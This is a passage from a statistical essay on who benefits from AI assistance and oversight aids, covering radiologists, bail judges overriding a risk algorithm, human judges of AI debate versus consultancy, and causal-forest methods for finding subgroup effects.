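Suppose the estimated effects have a standard deviation of 1.0 and a typical standard error of 0.8. The true effects then have a variance of 1.0 − 0.64 = 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.6. Yu and colleagues subtracted the noise in this way and then pulled each radiologist's estimate towards the average, with a stronger pull on noisier estimates.

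After this correction, the effects ranged from −1.3 to 1.4 points. The same radiologists' average errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so the AI noticeably helped some of them and hurt others, though the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The data came from a larger preregistered project with 227 radiologists, which Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) report in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They found no average improvement from AI help, although the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

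### Traits that did not predict who gained

In a survey after the experiment, 136 of the radiologists reported their years of experience, whether they specialized in chest radiology, and whether they had used AI tools before. Yu and colleagues used these three traits to predict who would gain. They fitted the prediction on half of the radiologists, applied it to the other half, and then swapped the halves, so they never tested a prediction on the radiologists they had fitted it on.

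For comparison, they also divided the radiologists at the median of their own estimated effects, as someone with perfect foresight would:

| Basis for dividing the radiologists | Effect in the group expected to gain less | Effect in the group expected to gain more | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own estimated effects | −0.36 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| The three traits | 0.09 | 0.07 | −0.02 |

The highly significant difference of 0.83 is not evidence that radiologists differ, because sorting people by an estimate and then comparing the top half with the bottom half always produces a gap. The figure is useful as a benchmark for the traits, none of which produced a difference close to that size.

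The traits could still have some value that the study missed. If the two estimates in the bottom row are independent, their difference has a 95% interval of roughly −0.47 to 0.43. The data therefore rule out the traits working nearly as well as perfect foresight, but they could still work half as well.

None of the three traits predicted the overall effect when used alone either. The researchers also tested each trait against each of the 15 findings. Chance alone would produce about two results significant at the 5% level in these 45 tests, and there was only one, for prior use of AI tools and fluid in the lungs. It was no longer significant after correction for multiple testing.

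Features of the case predicted the effect of AI help better than features of the radiologist did. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the truth, it reduced radiologists' errors by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, which was rare, it increased their errors by 17 points. Nobody knows in advance when the AI will be wrong, but people can see how confident it is. Agarwal and colleagues found that AI help improved diagnoses when the AI was very confident and worsened them when it was uncertain. They calculate that a hospital would do best to send most cases either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. Choosing the right cases for review may therefore matter as much as choosing the right reviewers.

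CheXpert gave only probabilities, without marking the location of any suspected problem on the image. Radiologists' traits might matter more or less with a system that explains its findings.

### Do junior readers gain most?

Many people expect AI to help juniors most, because they miss more and so have more room to improve. Two recent reviews contain some evidence for this, but also warnings that the evidence is weak.

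*Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seven studies of readers looking for small growths in lung CT scans. With AI, junior readers found 17.4 percentage points more of the growths, and senior readers found 11 points more. But the junior figure combines three studies, and its 95% interval, 3.3 to 31.6 points, easily includes the senior figure, which comes from a single study. Singh and colleagues say their intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation ignores that the same readers judged the same scans. They caution against taking the gap as evidence that juniors benefit more.

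The definition of "junior" also varies between studies. A reader with five years of experience counted as junior in one study and senior in another. A third study reported only a combined average for readers with two, six and eight years of experience, and the review counted them all as junior.

Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, avoided this problem by regrouping readers by their years of experience. Thirteen of the studies they reviewed had the necessary data. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that readers found, and specificity is the share of cancer-free cases that they correctly cleared:

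| Experience | Studies | Sensitivity, without and with AI | Specificity, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | 7 | 62% → 77% | 88% → 91% |
| 5 to 9 years | 6 | 63% → 77% | 79% → 89% |
| 10 years or more | 10 | 77% → 85% | 88% → 93% |

The least experienced readers gained the most in sensitivity, 15 points against 8 for the most experienced, but the least in specificity. The estimates are very imprecise. For example, the interval for the least experienced readers' sensitivity without AI runs from 44% to 77%. Each row draws on a different mix of studies, covering different cancers and types of scan, so some of the differences between rows may not be due to experience.

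Zhao and colleagues warn that many of the experience groups within studies contain only one reader. If a study has one junior and one senior, nobody can separate the effect of seniority from other differences between those two people. In the chest X-ray data, the gap of 0.83 points between the top and bottom halves implies that individual effects have a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. The difference between two radiologists picked at random then has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.7 points, even if seniority has no effect. Including more readers in each group would reduce this variation, but showing the same two people more scans would not.

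The reviews are not independent of each other either. Singh and colleagues took their only estimate for seniors from a Taiwanese study of three juniors and three seniors, which is also one of the two studies that Zhao and colleagues single out as evidence that juniors gain more. The other study had 18 readers and is more informative. In it, AI raised the sensitivity of readers with less than five years of experience to about that of readers with ten or more.

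Sensitivity alone is a poor measure of benefit, since a reader can raise it by flagging more of everything. Five of the studies that Singh and colleagues reviewed counted false alarms, and in four of those there were more with AI. In the chest X-ray data, averaged over the 15 findings, the estimated effects on sensitivity ranged from a gain of 2 points to a gain of 12, so the AI would appear to have helped every reader if sensitivity were the only measure. But the estimated effects on specificity, averaged the same way, ranged from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 3.

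The study with 140 readers found no reliable difference by experience, and the evidence that juniors gain more comes mostly from very small groups. Even so, juniors may well gain more on some tasks.

### Regression to the mean

A related claim is that the least accurate radiologists gain most from AI, whatever their seniority. Measuring each radiologist's error without AI and checking whether those with larger errors improve more is a poor test of this claim, because they tend to appear to improve more even when the AI helps everyone equally.

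A radiologist's measured error depends partly on skill and partly on luck, such as which cases came up. The group that scores worst without AI includes more than its share of unlucky people. Their luck will on average be ordinary when they work with AI, so they will seem to improve through regression to the mean. For the same reason, people who were lucky without AI will seem to get worse.

Let u* be a radiologist's true error without AI, a* the true error with AI, and e the luck in measuring u*. The measured error without AI is u = u* + e. Since e is part of both the baseline and the estimated gain, a regression of the gain on the baseline has this slope:

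slope = [Cov(u* − a*, u*) + Var(e)] / [Var(u*) + Var(e)]

If the AI helps everyone equally, the covariance and the true slope are both zero, but the estimated slope is Var(e) / [Var(u*) + Var(e)], the share of the variance in measured errors that is due to luck. If true errors have a standard deviation of 2 points and luck has a standard deviation of 1 point, the estimated slope is 1/(4 + 1) = 0.2. A radiologist whose measured error is 5 points above average will then seem to gain 1 point more than average from the AI, although the true gain is the same for everyone.

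Yu and colleagues demonstrated the problem on their own data. When they used the same cases to measure the baseline and the gain, the slope was 0.36 (p < 0.001), so weaker radiologists seemed to gain much more. They then measured the baseline on one set of cases and the gain on others, so that a lucky or unlucky case could no longer affect both. The slope was no longer significant. The table divides the range of errors without AI into five equal steps:

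| Error without AI | Apparent gain, same cases | Gain, separate cases |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −1.15 | −0.25 |
| Low | 0.08 | −0.21 |
| Middle | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| High | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Highest | 0.41 | −0.42 |

Regression to the mean affects studies that sort people by a test score and then use the same score to calculate their improvement. It does not explain the results for junior readers, because years of experience do not depend on luck during the test.

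Radiologists who made smaller errors without AI also made smaller errors with it (p < 0.001), even when the researchers measured the two on separate cases. Errors with AI averaged 8 points among the most accurate radiologists and 15 among the least accurate. A hospital choosing reviewers mainly needs to know who will be accurate with AI, and an ordinary test of skill helps predict that, even if it does not predict who will improve.

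### Bail judges who override an algorithm

Bail judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, who handled 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) and recommended detention for the riskiest 16%. The judges overrode 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations.

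Some judges release more people than others, which affects how much misconduct they see. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who is more lenient than the algorithm but ranks defendants in the same order would do exactly as well as the algorithm, so any difference comes from disagreement about who is risky.

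When a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody knows whether that person would have missed a court date or been arrested again. If the researchers had simply assumed the best or the worst about these defendants, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

The court's rota provided a solution. Judges worked in shifts, and which judge a defendant saw within a given period was close to random. The researchers checked that different judges received similar defendants. Each judge's caseload is therefore like a random sample from the same population, which allows the following steps:

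1. Take all defendants below a certain risk score. Some judges release nearly all of them, and others release fewer.
2. Plot each judge's release rate for this group against the misconduct rate among those released, and extend the trend to a release rate of 100%. This estimates the misconduct rate if the court released the whole group, as the algorithm would with that score as its cut-off.
3. Repeat this for other risk scores to obtain the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.
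4. Compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

On average, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random. The 90% estimate barely depends on how far the researchers extended the trend. When they stopped at the most lenient judge and made the assumption most favourable to the judges about the remaining defendants, the estimate fell only to 87%.

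The other 10%, about six judges, did better. The standard error of this share is 6 points, so the true share could be close to zero or above 20%. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that most judges made things worse than that a few made them better. Only about 5% of judges did better than a more sophisticated algorithm that the researchers built.

### Why the best judges look worse in the next sample

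The researchers could not just count the judges who had better records than the algorithm, because luck affects each record. A judge with an average caseload released about 500 defendants, about 16% of whom committed misconduct, so the standard error of that judge's misconduct rate is roughly 1.6 percentage points. For a judge with 100 cases, the minimum in the study, it is about 4 points, which is larger than the average gap between judges and the algorithm.

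Angelova and colleagues instead estimated how the judges' true gaps are distributed, allowing for the noise in each record. They then calculated each judge's probability of being worse than the algorithm and averaged these probabilities, which gave 90%. A simple count would give a substantially lower figure, because most judges were truly worse than the algorithm, and those who looked better than it by luck outnumbered those who looked worse by luck.

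A rough calculation suggests that a judge picked for beating the algorithm may only match it on later cases. If the average judge is 2.4 points worse than the algorithm and 90% of judges are worse than it, judges' true gaps from the algorithm have a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. With a standard error of 1.6 points, a little under 60% of the variation in measured records reflects real differences between judges. If a judge's record is 2 points better than the algorithm's, and so 4.4 points better than the average judge's, only about 2.5 of those 4.4 points are likely to be skill. The court should expect this judge to do about as well as the algorithm in the next sample of cases. If the same record came from only 100 cases, the court should expect the judge to do about 1.6 points worse than the algorithm.

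This is regression to the mean again. The court picked the judge partly for luck that will not repeat, so the judge does worse later without having lost any skill.

Some of the difference between judges persisted. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and used the earlier half, corrected for noise, to predict the later one. Among the 54 judges with at least 100 cases in each half, a predicted difference of 1 point corresponded to an actual difference of 0.69 points (standard error 0.27). The 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.2, so past records help predict later ones, but how much they help is uncertain.

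### Did traits identify the better judges?

Angelova and colleagues also compared the better judges with the rest and found no significant difference in years of experience, gender, race, political affiliation, whether they had a law degree or had worked as a prosecutor, or how often they overrode the algorithm. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group (standard error 12).

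Testing eight characteristics gives about a one in three chance that at least one will be significant by luck. The p-value for police experience is about 0.04, and multiplying it by eight to correct for the eight tests gives roughly 0.3. A court that wants to act on this result should first check it on other judges.

The "better" group could also include judges who were probably worse than the algorithm. Because each judge's record was so noisy, the researchers put judges in this group if their probability of being worse was below 90%, so a judge with an 85% probability of being worse would still qualify.

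The researchers found what they call suggestive differences in behaviour between the groups. For example, after judges heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points in the following shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed (standard error 2.2 for each group). The difference between the groups has a standard error of about 3.1 and a p-value near 0.06, so it is less certain than the separate results suggest.

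### Traits or records?

The evidence better supports predicting who oversees well from their measured record than from their years of experience. Judges' past decisions predicted their later ones, and radiologists' accuracy without AI predicted their accuracy with it. In both studies the researchers tested this on a separate set of cases, so luck in the first set could not have produced the result. Years of experience was not a reliable predictor in either study, although neither rules out modest effects.

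Traits are still easier to measure, and an employer has nothing else to go on when someone has never done the job. But a radiology department that reserved AI-assisted reading for its senior staff, or gave AI only to its juniors, would rely on a difference that the best available data do not confirm. Yu and colleagues recommend measuring how each radiologist responds to the system on cases like the hospital's own before deciding who should use it.

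By the rough figures above, a court would need about 1,800 cases per judge, three times the average caseload in the study, before 80% of the variation in judges' records reflected real differences between them rather than luck. It would also have to wait for the outcomes and deal with the missing ones. Testing is easier where the right answers are known, as with old scans that specialists have already reviewed. A hospital can give every reader the same scans, so that no one gets easier cases by luck, and can include enough wrong AI outputs to see who catches them.

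Records can also go out of date. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, then returned to normal soon afterwards. A scandal like the Dutch one might have a similar effect. An employer should therefore base a record on an ordinary period and update it when conditions change.

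Neither study tested a method of selecting reviewers. An organisation could do so by randomly assigning some offices to choose reviewers by seniority and others to choose them by test score, then comparing the errors that get through. Even without such a trial, it can avoid overestimating its reviewers by choosing them on one batch of cases and measuring their performance on another. It should also compare their performance with that of the AI working alone, since even the best available reviewer may make the decisions worse.

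## Judges of AI debates: subgroups recruited on purpose

The studies of radiologists and bail judges compared subgroups of whoever happened to take part. Researchers can also choose a trait in advance and recruit equal numbers of people with and without it. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) did this with beliefs about COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They report that people with mainstream beliefs benefited most from debate, a method of oversight.

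### Debate and consultancy

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate for questions that are too hard for a person to judge directly. Two AI systems take turns making short statements on opposite sides, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The judge can do this without knowing the answer, by seeing whose claims hold up when an equally able opponent attacks them. Debate works only if it is harder to defend a lie than to expose one.

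Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. A judge with limited time can directly check answers to a class of problems called NP. If two debaters argue perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes NP and probably much more. Human judges make mistakes and real debaters don't argue perfectly, so only experiments can show whether debate helps people.

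In early experiments with people, debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' answers to hard reading-comprehension questions, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). That paper's own experiment let judges ask questions and debaters quote evidence. It also introduced a comparison method called consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for one answer.

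Researchers usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) recounts that judges have been less accurate with this form of consultancy than with debate. When the consultants were human, they caused many of the judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence. Consultancy resembles the ordinary use of AI, where a person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

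### The COVID-19 experiment

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 68 as judges, 34 with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones. The sceptics believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific articles. One concerned whether cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. For each claim, a judge answered true or false and rated their confidence, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy with the language model GPT-4o, then answered again.

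| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Debate's lead afterwards (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 |

The overall lead is significant (p < 0.01). Debate also made judges' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. It improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. A judge who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is better than the judges scored after consultancy.

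Confidence also changed differently in the two groups. Rahman and colleagues found that, with debate, judges' confidence moved towards the truth by an average of 15.3 points in the mainstream group and 14.6 points among sceptics. With consultancy, it moved an average of 12.6 points away from the truth among mainstream judges and 6.9 points towards it among sceptics.

The comparison between debate and consultancy was not randomized. All 68 judges did consultancy first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and more carefully selected, which could account for some of debate's lead. Accuracy before the sessions was only about 2 points higher in the debate phase, but this accuracy does not measure how well judges weigh arguments.

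### Did mainstream judges benefit more?

In the abstract, Rahman and colleagues describe the improvement as "most significant for judges with mainstream beliefs". Debate's lead was significant among mainstream judges but not among sceptics (p = 0.2), which does not establish that the groups differ.

The researchers tested whether debate's lead over consultancy differed between mainstream and sceptical judges, and the interaction was not significant (p = 0.13). The odds ratio was 1.55, where 1 would mean no difference, with a 95% interval from 0.87 to 2.74. They acknowledge this in an appendix, but in a heading in the main results they write that debate "equalizes performance across belief groups while consultancy favors skeptical views". Neither claim has firm support. Mainstream judges did not do significantly worse than sceptics with consultancy (p = 0.11), and the interval for debate includes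 substantial differences in either direction.

The word "benefit" is also misleading here, because debate improved accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The gap comes from consultancy, which lowered the accuracy of mainstream judges and raised that of sceptics. The published breakdown makes it possible to calculate how often judges ended up right, depending on which side the consultant had argued:

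| Consultant's position | Mainstream judges right | Sceptical judges right |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 86% | 82% |
| Wrong | 29% | 47% |

The groups did about equally well when the consultant was correct, but sceptics resisted wrong advice more often. This pattern is exploratory. People who distrust official advice on vaccines may also be slower to believe a chatbot, but the experiment cannot show whether this explains the difference.

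The breakdown also shows how much the result depends on a consultant who is wrong half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats such forced false advocacy as a weakness of the usual comparison, because it handicaps consultancy. Suppose the consultant were right in 90% of cases and judges responded to right and wrong advice as they did in the experiment:

mainstream: 0.9 × 86% + 0.1 × 29% ≈ 80%

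sceptical: 0.9 × 82% + 0.1 × 47% ≈ 78%

Both groups would then do better with consultancy than they did with debate, and mainstream judges would no longer be at a disadvantage. Consultancy would start to do better than debate once the consultant was right about 74% of the time for mainstream judges and 63% for sceptics. An organisation would need to know how often its own system is wrong before applying the belief result to its reviewers.

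The final conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change to those about COVID-19. Debate outperformed consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The abstract repeats the claim about mainstream judges but gives separate figures for the two belief groups only for COVID-19.

### Many judgments by few people

The experiment has 448 consultancy sessions and 448 debate sessions, but only 68 judges. Each judge did an average of 6.6 consultancy sessions, and each of the 51 who continued did an average of 8.8 debates. Sessions by the same judge are not independent, since a careless judge will tend to be careless in all of them. If each judge does m sessions and the correlation between two sessions by the same judge is ρ, then n sessions carry only as much information about the average judge as this many independent ones:

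effective number of sessions = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With a correlation of 0.1 between sessions by the same judge, the 227 consultancy sessions by mainstream judges provide about as much information as 146 independent ones. This correction matters less for comparing debate with consultancy, because many judges used both methods and the effect of their general carefulness largely cancels out.

Rahman and colleagues account for repeated judgments in their test of the interaction by including a random effect for each judge, which lets some judges be more accurate overall than others. They don't account for them in every analysis. They report that mainstream judges abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of consultancy sessions, with a z-score of −4.21. Treating every session as if it came from a different person gives exactly that z-score.

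The interval for the interaction shows how large a difference the experiment could detect. On the logarithmic scale, the standard error is:

(ln 2.74 − ln 0.87) / 3.92 ≈ 0.29

For 80% power, the true interaction must be 2.8 standard errors from zero, or 0.82 in log-odds, which is an odds ratio of about 2.3. At accuracies near 65%, that is roughly 19 percentage points, compared with the 10.5 points observed. For the experiment to have a good chance of detecting the difference, debate's lead would have to be about 24 points in one group and 5 in the other.

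Even this threshold is probably too low, because the model does not let judges differ in how much more debate helps them than consultancy does. If the true benefit varies between judges with a standard deviation of 15 points, then comparing two groups of 34 judges adds a standard error of:

15 × √(2/34) ≈ 3.6 points

More sessions per judge would not reduce this part of the error. Even if every judge had assessed thousands of claims, the smallest interaction the experiment could detect with 80% power would be about 10 points. With the actual number of sessions, it is about 20. Reducing it to 10 by adding judges would take about 136 on each side, each doing as many sessions as before.

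The model also has no term for individual claims, although each claim received about seven judgments on average. If mainstream judges happened to get claims on which a false argument is unusually persuasive, their errors would appear in the model as an effect of their beliefs. A random effect for each claim would allow for this.

### What recruiting by belief gains

Recruiting equal groups avoids the imprecision of a small subgroup. If 10% of the population held these sceptical beliefs, a random sample of 68 would include only about seven sceptics. Screening 650 people to find 34 on each side costs far less than running hundreds of extra judges through 11-minute sessions.

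The survey also recorded beliefs before the task, so the task could not change which group a judge belonged to. That was possible when Dutch civil servants reported their familiarity with algorithms. Recruiting by belief also commits researchers to a comparison, much as a preregistration does, because they would be unlikely to screen hundreds of people for their views on vaccines unless they intended to compare the two groups. But it leaves the outcome, the control variables and the direction of the prediction open. Rahman and colleagues controlled for political stance when they analysed consultancy and for urban or rural residence when they analysed debate. They chose these controls partly through a stepwise procedure, which adds or drops variables according to how well they fit the data.

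Recruiting judges by belief does not separate the effect of the belief from the effects of traits that come with it. Vaccine sceptics may differ from other people in education, politics and trust in experts, and any of these could change how they respond to an AI adviser. As with the Dutch scandal, a difference between existing groups is not evidence of causal moderation, so persuading a sceptic that vaccines work might not change how that person judges a debate. The two groups were about equally accurate on the claims before any AI help, so knowing that a judge is sceptical does little to predict whether that judge started out wrong.

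The overall lead of 10 points also reflects an artificial mix of people, because it is an average over equal numbers of mainstream and sceptical judges. If 90% of an organisation's reviewers held mainstream beliefs and the group estimates were exact, the lead would be about 14 points. The experiment provides no evidence about people with mixed views, such as those who trust vaccines but not masks, because they belonged to neither group.

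### The 2026 study of human and AI judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) avoided repeated judgments by giving each person only one debate or consultancy. The experiment had 507 participants and five versions, some of which included group discussion. The topics were scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules or supercomputers.

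Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not developed aircraft that can fly faster than sound. The researchers call those who chose correctly "grounded" and the rest "erroneous", and kept the groups similar in size by randomly removing responses from the larger one where necessary. Participants then answered a more specific question, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and answered again:

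| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 61.7% → 70.2% (47 people) | 60.4% → 58.3% (48 people) |
| Erroneous | 20.0% → 44.4% (45 people) | 37.5% → 34.4% (32 people) |
| All | 41.3% → 57.6% (92 people) | 51.3% → 48.8% (80 people) |

Overall, accuracy improved significantly with debate (p = 0.028) but did not change significantly with consultancy. Comparing the two changes directly, using the published counts, gives p ≈ 0.03. But the debate group started 10 points lower, and comparing final accuracy alone gives p ≈ 0.24. The study supports debate, though less firmly than the two separate results suggest.

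Erroneous judges gained 24 points from debate and grounded judges gained 9, which looks like the reverse of the COVID-19 result. Carro and colleagues call the pattern descriptive and point out that erroneous judges had more room to improve. Debate corrected similar shares of the people whose first specific answer was wrong, 6 of 18 grounded judges (33%) and 13 of 36 erroneous ones (36%), so the erroneous group gained more mainly because more of its members started out wrong.

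The study by Carro and colleagues does not test the difference that Rahman and colleagues report, so it neither confirms nor contradicts it. Carro and colleagues deliberately chose unfamiliar subjects to see how debate works when prior beliefs are weak. Someone who wrongly thinks that supercomputers have not reached a certain speed need not distrust scientists or be attached to the belief.

The estimate would be too imprecise to settle the matter even if the two kinds of belief were comparable. Debate's lead in final accuracy was 11.9 points among judges with grounded beliefs and 10.1 among those with erroneous beliefs. The interaction is therefore 1.8 points, with a 95% interval from about −27 to 31, which includes both zero and the 10.5 points from the COVID-19 experiment. The researchers based their minimum sample size on an interaction between method and prior belief, but they report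 no test of that interaction for the human judges.

Both studies also compared judges by their initial confidence. In the COVID-19 experiment, debate's lead over consultancy was 20 points among judges with low initial confidence and 7 points among those with high confidence. In the 2026 study, less confident judges gained about 4 points more from debate than confident ones, but the difference was not significant (p > 0.15). Initial confidence would be a reasonable moderator to register in a new experiment, since the difference was in the same direction in two quite different samples.

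Researchers can assign a belief to AI judges instead of recruiting judges who already hold it. Carro and colleagues instructed the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, to hold either the correct or the incorrect general belief, so the two sets of judges differed only in that belief. The model's final accuracy was 93% after debate and 75% after consultancy when it held the correct belief, but 8% after debate and 21% after consultancy when it held the incorrect one. The assigned belief reversed which method worked better, and with about 200 judgments in each condition, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

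But the pattern did not hold for every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the incorrect belief, improved from 4% to 20% after debate. The models were told to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and Carro and colleagues warn that the results may partly reflect how each model resolved the conflict between these two instructions. People's doubts about vaccines do not come from an instruction, so the AI results cannot replace the missing evidence on human judges.

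## Causal forests: letting an algorithm search for subgroups

Before recruiting any judges, Rahman and colleagues decided to compare people by their beliefs about COVID-19. Researchers often suspect that a safeguard helps some overseers more than others but don't know which of, say, fifteen recorded characteristics matter or where to divide people. A causal forest is a machine-learning method that estimates how a treatment effect varies with many characteristics at once, so researchers don't have to pick the subgroups by hand.

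### How the method works

The forest estimates the conditional average effect, which is the average effect among people with a given set of characteristics. Let Y(1) be a person's outcome with the safeguard, Y(0) the outcome without it, and X the person's characteristics:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

A subgroup effect is the simplest case, where x is one trait. With fifteen traits, hardly any two people match exactly, so an estimate for one person has to use data from similar people. Most of the method is for deciding who counts as similar.

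A causal forest starts with a decision tree. Suppose an experiment tests a warning on 800 reviewers. The algorithm compares many ways of dividing them into two groups and calculates the warning's effect in each group. Dividing them at five years of experience gives effects of 16 and 4 percentage points, while dividing them at age 40 gives 11 and 9. The algorithm chooses the division by experience because it produces the largest difference in effects. It then divides each group in the same way and stops when the groups would become too small. The final groups are called leaves. An ordinary prediction tree divides people by differences in outcomes rather than effects, so it might separate good reviewers from poor ones even if the warning helped both equally.

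Some divisions show large differences partly by chance, so choosing the largest makes the leaves look more different than they are. Honest estimation reduces this problem by using one part of the data to choose the divisions and another to estimate the effects. The tutorial chapter *Behavioral case study #1* illustrates this with an experiment that reminded students in New York to renew their financial aid. In one leaf, the reminders appeared to lower the renewal rate by 64.8 percentage points in the data used to build the tree, but by only 5.8 points in the other part. None of the 21 differences between pairs of the tree's seven leaves was significant after a Bonferroni correction, although the sample contained 17,755 students.

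*How Do Applied Researchers Use the Causal Forest?* (Rehill, 2024) explains that the standard version of the method also residualizes the outcome and the treatment. Before growing the final trees, it fits one model to predict each person's outcome from their characteristics, m(X), and another to predict their chance of being treated, e(X). It then subtracts these predictions from the person's actual outcome and treatment. The outcome residual leaves out differences that the characteristics would have produced anyway. The treatment residual matters most in observational studies, where some kinds of people are more likely to be treated. In an experiment that assigns people by coin toss, e(X) is 0.5 for everyone.

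A single tree is unstable, because a few different participants can change the first division and everything below it. The forest therefore contains thousands of trees, each grown on a different random part of the sample. To estimate the effect for a person with characteristics x, the algorithm gives every participant i a weight, αᵢ(x), which is larger the more often that participant falls in the same leaf as x. The estimate is a weighted regression of outcome residuals on treatment residuals:

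τ̂(x) = Σ αᵢ(x)(Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ))(Wᵢ − e(Xᵢ)) / Σ αᵢ(x)(Wᵢ − e(Xᵢ))²

W is 1 for treated participants and 0 for the rest. In a made-up example with a coin toss, only four reviewers resemble the person of interest:

| Reviewer | Weight | Warned? | Errors corrected | Predicted | Outcome residual | Treatment residual | Weight × both residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | Yes | 70% | 50% | 20 | 0.5 | 3.00 |
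| B | 0.3 | No | 45% | 50% | −5 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.2 | Yes | 60% | 55% | 5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.2 | No | 40% | 55% | −15 | −0.5 | 1.50 |

The last column adds up to 5.75. The squared treatment residual is 0.25 for everyone and the weights add up to 1, so the estimated effect is 5.75 / 0.25 = 23 points. On average, the warned reviewers did 14 points better than predicted and the others did 9 points worse, which is also a difference of 23 points.

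### Why a wide spread of predictions proves little

A causal forest predicts an effect for every participant, and researchers often plot these predictions in a histogram. If the predictions range from −5 to 25 points, the warning seems to harm some reviewers and greatly help others.

Noise alone can produce such a picture. Suppose the warning raises corrections by exactly 10 points for everyone, and each prediction effectively draws on 100 similar reviewers, half of them warned. If reviewers' scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, each prediction has a standard error of 2 × 30/√100 = 6 points. About a third of the predictions would be more than 6 points off, and about one in twenty would be below zero. Predictions for similar people also share much of their data, so they tend to be wrong in the same direction, which can make noise look like a real subgroup.

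A histogram of estimated effects can also be narrower than the spread of the true effects. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2024) point out in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* that when few participants closely resemble the person whose effect is being estimated, the forest has to use less similar people, which pulls the estimate towards the overall average. The histogram's width is therefore a poor guide to how much the true effects vary.

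### Checks on data the forest has not used

To test whether the variation is real, researchers need to compare the predictions with data that did not produce them. They usually do this by cross-fitting, which means dividing the sample into, say, ten parts and predicting the effects in each part with a forest grown on the other nine.

The calibration test measures how closely differences in predicted effects match differences in actual effects. Researchers regress the outcome on the predicted effect multiplied by (W − p), where W is 1 for treated people and 0 for everyone else, and p is the share of people treated. A slope of 1 means the predictions are the right size on average, and a slope of 0 means they are only noise. With a slope of 0.5, two groups whose predicted effects are 10 points apart have actual effects about 5 points apart.

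Researchers can also sort people by predicted effect, divide them into equal groups, and compare treated with untreated people within each group. This gives a fair estimate for each group even if the predictions are too large or too small. If the forest ranks people well, the effects should rise from the lowest group to the highest.

The rank-weighted average treatment effect, or RATE, uses the whole ranking instead of a few groups. In a common version, researchers calculate how far the average effect among the top 10% of people by predicted effect exceeds the overall average, do the same for every percentage up to 100, and average the results. If a warning helps half of the reviewers by 20 points and does nothing for the rest, a perfect ranking has a RATE of 6.9 points and a random ranking has a RATE of zero. *Agent Verifiers in Counterfactual Analysis* (Murugaboopathy, Alam and colleagues,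 2026) divides the RATE by its standard error, which gives a ratio that readers can interpret like any other test statistic.

None of these checks identifies the traits that matter. For that, researchers often use the best linear projection, which is a regression of estimated individual effects on traits. It does not use the forest's predictions directly. It uses a corrected score for each person:

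score = predicted effect + [(W − p) / (p(1 − p))] × (actual outcome − predicted outcome)

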